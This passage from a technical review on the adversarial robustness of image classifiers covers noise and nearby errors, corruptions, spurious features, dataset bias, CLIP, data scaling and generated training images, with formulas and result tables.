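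Adversarial training helped more with paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network had a ρ of 22.7 points on these images and was 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart. Zhang and Zhu similarly found that adversarial training makes networks more accurate on restyled photographs.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

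Random noise is more closely related mathematically to adversarial examples than a new test set is. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start with a classifier whose errors near an image all lie beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the image. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If μ now stands for the error rate in noise, then

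$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise itself is much longer. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, its typical length is

$$\sigma\sqrt n=0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$$

The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image would move each pixel value by about one step out of 255.

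This explains how a network can label 99% of very noisy images correctly and still fail under a tiny, well-aimed change, even if its decision boundary has no strange shape. Moving the boundary out to a distance of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, would require an error rate of about 1 in 3.5 million in this noise.

The calculation does not explain why a network misclassifies 1% of noisy images. The cause could be the training images, the learning method or both.

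To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to that class was 0.246, and PGD found it at 0.189.

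A related result for images that already contain noise does not assume a flat boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from concentration of measure for Gaussian noise, and a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the error rate allows. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so making their noisy images much safer would require reducing the error rate in noise.

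### Where the flat boundary fails

No such theorem applies to the original, noise-free image, because the boundary can curve around it. Of the networks tested on photographs, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the formula. Its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise.

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3 is a more extreme case. It resists small attacks, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues note that the adversarially trained network appears to apply a threshold to its input. Like rounding, this protects black-and-white digits from small changes, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and at this level it would push about 5% of pixels across a threshold at 0.5. The network's decision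 boundary fits the box of allowed ℓ∞ changes and is far from flat.

The formula also describes only the nearest errors that PGD finds. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that other adversarial examples lie in small, irregular regions, which random noise would rarely hit.

### Common corruptions

Random noise is one of the common corruptions that researchers use to test classifiers. If nearby errors and errors in noise have the same origin, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared three networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaging over five levels of severity:

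| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training | Training with noise, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Lower contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average over all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both kinds of training helped greatly with noise and glass blur, and training with noise also gave some robustness to attacks. But both made the network much worse in fog and at low contrast. The averages don't show this because they are about 5 points higher than with standard training.

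The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that better robustness to ℓ2 attacks provably gives better robustness to random noise. The guarantee doesn't extend to changes that ℓ2 distance describes poorly, such as fog and lower contrast, which can change every pixel by a large amount while leaving the object easy to recognise. Fog and lower contrast also mainly affect low frequencies, and Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated there.

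The exception for contrast also appears across many networks. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 architectures and found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated fairly strongly with accuracy under every corruption tested except contrast.

### Adversarial training and background cues

An object's background is another cue that a new dataset can change. It is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label without determining it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. This contrasts with earlier accounts, which often attributed adversarial vulnerability to spurious features, suggesting that adversarial training should reduce reliance on them.

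They analyse a linear model with weights θ that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious ones. With normally distributed data, the average squared error under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here σ_θ is the typical size of the model's error without an attack, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights, measured by a norm q that depends on the kind of attack. For ℓ2 attacks this norm is the Euclidean length of θ, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

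Suppose a model gives one core feature a weight of 1. If three spurious features always have the same value as the core one, the model can make identical predictions by giving all four a weight of 1/4. The length of the weight vector θ falls from 1 to 0.5, so an ℓ2 attack does half as much damage. The sum of the weights is still 1, so the damage from an ℓ∞ attack doesn't change.

An ℓ∞ attack leads the model to use a spurious feature only if that feature is larger in scale than the core feature. For example, a spurious feature that is always three times the core feature needs only a third of the weight to give the same prediction. In both cases, the model becomes more robust to attack but fails if the spurious features stop matching the core one.

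Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, they compared accuracy with backgrounds from the same class and backgrounds chosen at random. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than standard networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 9.7% in relative terms for a standard ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. On images of land and water birds with swapped backgrounds, the gap was larger for all the ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. These results are good evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds and weak evidence that ℓ∞ training does, much as the linear model predicts.

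Their evidence is less convincing for ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. They found that adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on it. But less accurate networks tend to keep a smaller share even without adversarial training. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, for example, the best network kept 87% of its accuracy and AlexNet kept 78%, and neither was adversarially trained. Effective robustness would be a fairer measure.

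In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues changed the training data. They slightly raised the red values in most images from five CIFAR-10 classes and the green values in most images from the other five, then trained ResNet-18s. On test images with the same tints, accuracy under attack was higher when the tint had predicted the class group more reliably in training. This gain was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. A tint can be hard for an attacker to remove because it covers the whole image. Cancelling a tint of 8/255 in all 1,024 red values takes an ℓ2 change of about 1.0, twice the usual limit on an attack.

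A spurious feature can therefore make a classifier more robust to attack, as long as the test images also contain it. The experiment supports the selection reading, since changing only the data changed robust accuracy. It also shows that robust accuracy can rise on one dataset for a reason that would not apply to another.

### When the trade-off reverses

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which training on adversarially perturbed data reduces a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. Their data have one core and one spurious feature, each normally distributed around a different mean for each class. They varied how well each feature separates the classes and how often the spurious one agrees with the label. They trained a linear classifier, used it to perturb the training data, and trained a second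 classifier on the perturbed data. Their test data were balanced so that the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

With ℓ2 perturbations, the second classifier generally did no better than the first and often did worse. With ℓ∞ perturbations, it did better in many cases where the spurious feature agreed with the label only moderately often. When the spurious feature almost always agreed with the label, the second classifier outperformed the first only if the core feature separated the classes better.

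Separation may matter because an ℓ∞ attack moves both features by the same amount. If the core feature's class means are at ±2 and the spurious feature's are at ±1, a shift of 0.1 removes 5% of the core signal and 10% of the spurious signal. The second classifier may therefore benefit from relying more on the core feature. If the spurious feature separates the classes better, the effect reverses.

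These results may help explain why Moayeri and colleagues found mixed effects for ℓ∞ training. However, Wang, Pan and Wang tested only linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data. They point out that nobody has a good way to measure how well the core and spurious features of real photographs separate the classes, so the theory can't yet predict which case applies to ImageNet.

### Robust accuracy on shifted images

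Most of these tests measure how adversarially trained networks perform on shifted images without an attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also attacked the shifted images in *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark with 23 image shifts and six kinds of attack not used in training. They found that robust accuracy falls considerably under shift, so a score on the original test set overstates how well a defence will work on photographs collected in other ways.

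Robust accuracy on the original test set still predicted robust accuracy on the shifted images well. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, had reported a linear trend for three CIFAR-10 shifts, using 39 networks. *OODRobustBench* found an almost perfect linear trend over many more shifts, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 706 networks that differed widely in architecture and training. Recht and colleagues found a similar trend for clean accuracy. The trend in robust accuracy suggests that existing defences become more robust to attacks on shifted images mainly by becoming more robust on the original ones, and that few do better than the trend predicts.

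Clean accuracy does not predict robust accuracy in this way. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that networks with standard training usually have almost no robustness to attack, however accurate they are, while several other training methods provide some. Among networks with standard training, a more accurate one will therefore usually do better on a rebuilt test set but be about as easy to attack as the others.

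## Training on broader and larger datasets

Most of the more accurate networks that exceeded Taori and colleagues' trend had trained on very large datasets. Such datasets are usually also more varied, so either size or variety could explain the improvement. Neither necessarily makes a network more robust to adversarial attacks.

### Telling datasets apart

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested how easily a classifier can tell datasets from one another. A classifier could not do this if every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world. They used this test because comparing a dataset with the whole visual world would require an unbiased sample of that world, which nobody has.

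Torralba and Efros took 1,000 training images from each of 12 datasets and trained linear SVMs on simple descriptors, including HOG, to identify which dataset an image came from. The best SVM was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added images. Some of the datasets had different purposes, such as street scenes or single objects, so they repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe were often partly hidden by other objects.

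They also trained car classifiers on each of six datasets, with the same number of images from each, and tested them on all six. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is 100 if it ranks every image with a car above every image without one. The average was 53.4 on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5 on the others. The Caltech-101 classifier's score fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while the PASCAL classifier's fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. A high score on a dataset's own test images is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier trained on it will do on other datasets. These classifiers used hand-crafted features, so the problem can occur without learned features.

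Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the identification test on much larger collections. They trained a convolutional network on a million images from each of three datasets: YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of the web). The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. As a control, they split one dataset at random into several pretend datasets. Networks could only memorise which pretend dataset each image belonged to, and this became infeasible as the number of images grew.

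With three further collections (LAION, ImageNet and a set of Wikipedia images), there are 20 ways to choose three of the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. The four lowest results come from the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which are both drawn from Common Crawl. A network that always recognised the third collection but had to guess between these two would score

$$\frac13+\frac23\cdot\frac12=66.7\%$$

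which is close to the four results of 62.8% to 72.1%. Much of what identifies a collection therefore seems to depend on where its images come from, and having a billion of them does not remove it.

An identifiable dataset can still be good for general training. Suppose two datasets P and Q follow the same rule for labelling images, and let a* be the accuracy of the best possible classifier at telling them apart, with half the images from each. Then for any object classifier f,

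$$\big|\text{acc}_P(f)-\text{acc}_Q(f)\big|\ \le\ 2a^{*}-1$$

If a* is 50%, every object classifier is equally accurate on both datasets. If a* is 90%, accuracy can differ by up to 80 points, but it might not differ at all, since the only difference between the datasets could be something like image compression. The same limit applies to robust accuracy. Identification tests therefore show that these "general" datasets are not neutral samples of the world, but they don't measure how much accuracy a classifier will lose by moving between them. Liu and He found that features learned for identifying an image's dataset also helped with recognising objects, which suggests that the datasets differ partly in what their images show.

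Researchers in other fields now use the test to look for bias. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists examples with driving scenes, licence plates and 15 public datasets of brain scans.

### Why CLIP copes better with new photographs

CLIP learns from images and their captions. One network, f, turns an image into a list of numbers, and another, g, does the same for a text. Contrastive training makes the two lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. To classify an image x, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class c and picks the closest:

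$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\ \cos\big(f(x),\,g(\text{“a photo of a } c\text{”})\big)$$

OpenAI's original CLIP models, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, lose about 6 points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, while most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible reasons for this and looked for evidence on each. They measured effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what a network's ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts:

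| Possible reason | Comparison | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Random subsets of a training set, in earlier studies | Unchanged |
| Captions during training | The same images with captions or with class labels | About the same |
| Text prompts during testing | More than a hundred ways of wording the class descriptions | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone | Little or none |
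| Distribution of images | Training on YFCC instead of ImageNet | Clearly higher |

To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. For 94% of the images, this text included the class name. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 on these images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the images and class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend, far below that of OpenAI's models. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

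They then removed most of the language from a set of 15 million YFCC images that produces robust CLIP models. They trained a vision transformer on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had similar effective robustness.

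Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

The experiments are strong evidence that the distribution of images matters, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason. Fang and colleagues did not measure diversity or vary it separately, and YFCC differs from ImageNet in other ways. Two of their test sets consist of sketches and artistic renditions, which are not much of a distribution shift if the training images already include many such pictures. The conclusion about the number of images also relies on earlier experiments with other datasets, because Fang and colleagues could not take subsets of OpenAI's private collection.

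Their claim that data determine robustness is also limited to natural shifts. They excluded adversarial perturbations from the study.

### Data size and model size in 36 networks

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 networks with between 1.2 million and 22 billion training images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that a network mislabels after an alteration. Across the 36 networks, the average rate fell with the number of training images D and, in a separate fit, with the number of weights N:

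$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}D,\qquad \text{ASR}=141.18-13.39\log_{10}N$$

A tenfold increase in images is therefore associated with a rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in network size with a rate 13.4 points lower. Over the full range of dataset sizes, the data line falls from 36.3% at 1.2 million images to 22.9% at 22 billion, an improvement of about 13.5 points for 18,000 times as many images.

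Even this overstates the effect of data, because larger networks usually train on larger datasets. The correlation between the two sizes was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both together:

$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}N$$

Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted rate by only 2 points when network size is held fixed. Most of the apparent benefit of more data came from larger networks, or from something else that large networks have in common.

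The most robust network in the study, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3%. It learned without labels from a curated set of 142 million images. The data line predicts 29.8% for a set of that size and would reach 10.3% only at about 200 trillion images. Allowing for the network's 1.1 billion weights lowers the prediction to 20.4%, still twice the actual rate. SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as much data, were almost as robust as DINOv2-G.

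Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of DINOv2's images. That may be right, but DINOv2 also has its own training method, and the study included no network trained the same way on unselected images. The CLIP models allow a closer comparison because several share an architecture. Those trained on more images were almost always more robust, although their datasets also differed in how strictly the builders had filtered them.

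For their "attacks", Zimmerli and colleagues changed hue, saturation, contrast or brightness at random, laid geometric patterns or other objects over the image, and used standard sets of corruptions and artistic renditions. None of these changes was optimised to exploit the weaknesses of a particular network, so the attack success rate here is closer to a loss of accuracy on shifted images. They say the trends still need to be tested with gradient-based attacks.

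An ordinary ResNet-50 lost accuracy even under a faint geometric pattern. After only three passes through ImageNet with patterns on half the images, it came close to human accuracy. A much more broadly trained DINOv2 network also came close. But training the ResNet-50 on patterns did not help it with patterns in unfamiliar colours.

### CLIP under white-box attack

Broad training data do almost nothing for a standard network under white-box attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, attacked several CLIP models at 4/255 with the two forms of PGD from AutoAttack. They used 1,000 images from each of 15 datasets, and OpenAI's CLIP scored 0% on every one. These are the results for ImageNet and for Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models:

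| Model | Images used for adversarial training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Cars, clean | Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | none | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| CLIP with FARE | ImageNet | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | ImageNet | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| ΔCLIP | DataComp | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

TeCoA and FARE briefly apply adversarial training to a finished CLIP model. TeCoA trains the model to match attacked images with the right class names. FARE uses no labels and trains the model to keep the features of an attacked image close to those of the original. Wang, Xie and colleagues built ΔCLIP by training its image network on attacked images from the start, using more than five billion samples.

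A weaker attack might reveal a small benefit of broad data that a score of zero could hide. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), a standard CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.4% to 3.8% under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255. Its average accuracy over 15 other datasets fell from 62.5% to 7.9%. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Dapello and colleagues attacked with the same perturbation limit kept about 1% on ImageNet. The architectures and attacks differ, but training on hundreds of millions of web images instead of ImageNet seems to have raised accuracy under attack by a few points at most.

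Adversarial fine-tuning made far more difference. With FARE, the CLIP model in the 2026 study kept 26.0% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 30.9% on the other datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses web images with their captions for fine-tuning and reports an average robust accuracy of 35.6% at 1/255, or 38.4% with extra loss terms that constrain the model's response to attacked images. The two averages cover different attacks and datasets, so they don't show which fine-tuning set is better.

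Broader training data does seem to help once training includes attacks. The models fine-tuned on ImageNet were reasonably robust there, but kept at most 12.7% on the car photographs, where ΔCLIP kept 88.0%. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet because its images are not varied enough. But on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP kept only 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for the FARE model.

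This pattern fits the interaction reading, in which the effect of the data depends on the training rule. However, ΔCLIP differs from the fine-tuned models in more than its data. It is larger, was trained adversarially throughout instead of briefly at the end, and used additional machine-written captions. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would have to give the same network equally long adversarial training on ImageNet and on DataComp.

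### Adding generated images

For small datasets, a generative model can supply extra training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and sample complexity theory suggests that robust learning can need many more images than accurate learning. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce millions of new images that resemble the originals.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images while keeping the architecture and the length of adversarial training the same. They drew on 50 million generated images and tested with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255:

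| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images raised robust accuracy by up to 17 points, and a network trained only on them did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of generated and real images. The generator imitates the distribution of the original images, so most of this gain probably comes from having more samples rather than from a broader distribution. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that an adversarially trained network was much more robust on its training images than on test images. The generated images may also be more typical of their classes than the photographs, and therefore easier to learn from.

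*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, measured how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used seven versions of the generated data, of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. They then fitted the test loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, to the formula

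$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E′ remains however large they become. Both B′ and E′ depend on the FID. For one of the better generators, with an FID of 1.76, E′ was 0.56. For a hypothetical perfect generator it was 0.48. Even slightly unrealistic images therefore limit what more of them can achieve.

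Generator quality also affects how best to divide extra computation between model size and number of images. Given a hundred times as much computation, the best split with a good generator is about 13 times as many weights and 7 times as many images, compared with about 29 times as many weights and 3.5 times as many images with the poorest one.

Using these fits, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million samples, mostly generated, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, up from a previous record of about 71%. But the fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. They estimate that matching their human participants would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates the curve by a factor of several hundred million. It also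 assumes the same kind of network and training, though a better method could follow a different curve.

They attribute the limit to attacked images that no longer show the labelled object. On 39% of the images they judged invalid, most of the participants made the same wrong choice as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the average human accuracy 96.46%. The invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, so they account for little more than a quarter of the network's errors. The participants were three members of the research team, and their 90.46% accuracy may be close to the fitted limit partly by chance.

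### The best robust accuracies

The most robust networks on CIFAR-10 now reach about 75% robust accuracy, and several of them rely on generated data. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with a larger transformer and longer training. The number of distinct generated images they used was a tenth of the number of training samples used for Bartoldson and colleagues' record network. The RobustBench leader in Bunzel's comparison still scores slightly higher.

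On ImageNet, the largest gain came from adversarial training on web images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained very large vision transformers on DataComp and then on ImageNet. They beat the previous record for robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 11.4 points. Their best network, ViT-g/14, has a robust accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 62.12% for the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench.

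| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transformer, 50 million generated images | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Convolutional network, 500 million samples | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14, DataComp and ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 78.8% | 62.12% |

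The larger dataset also narrowed the gap in clean accuracy. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0%, 12.2 points above the RobustBench leader but only 7.1 above ViT-g/14.
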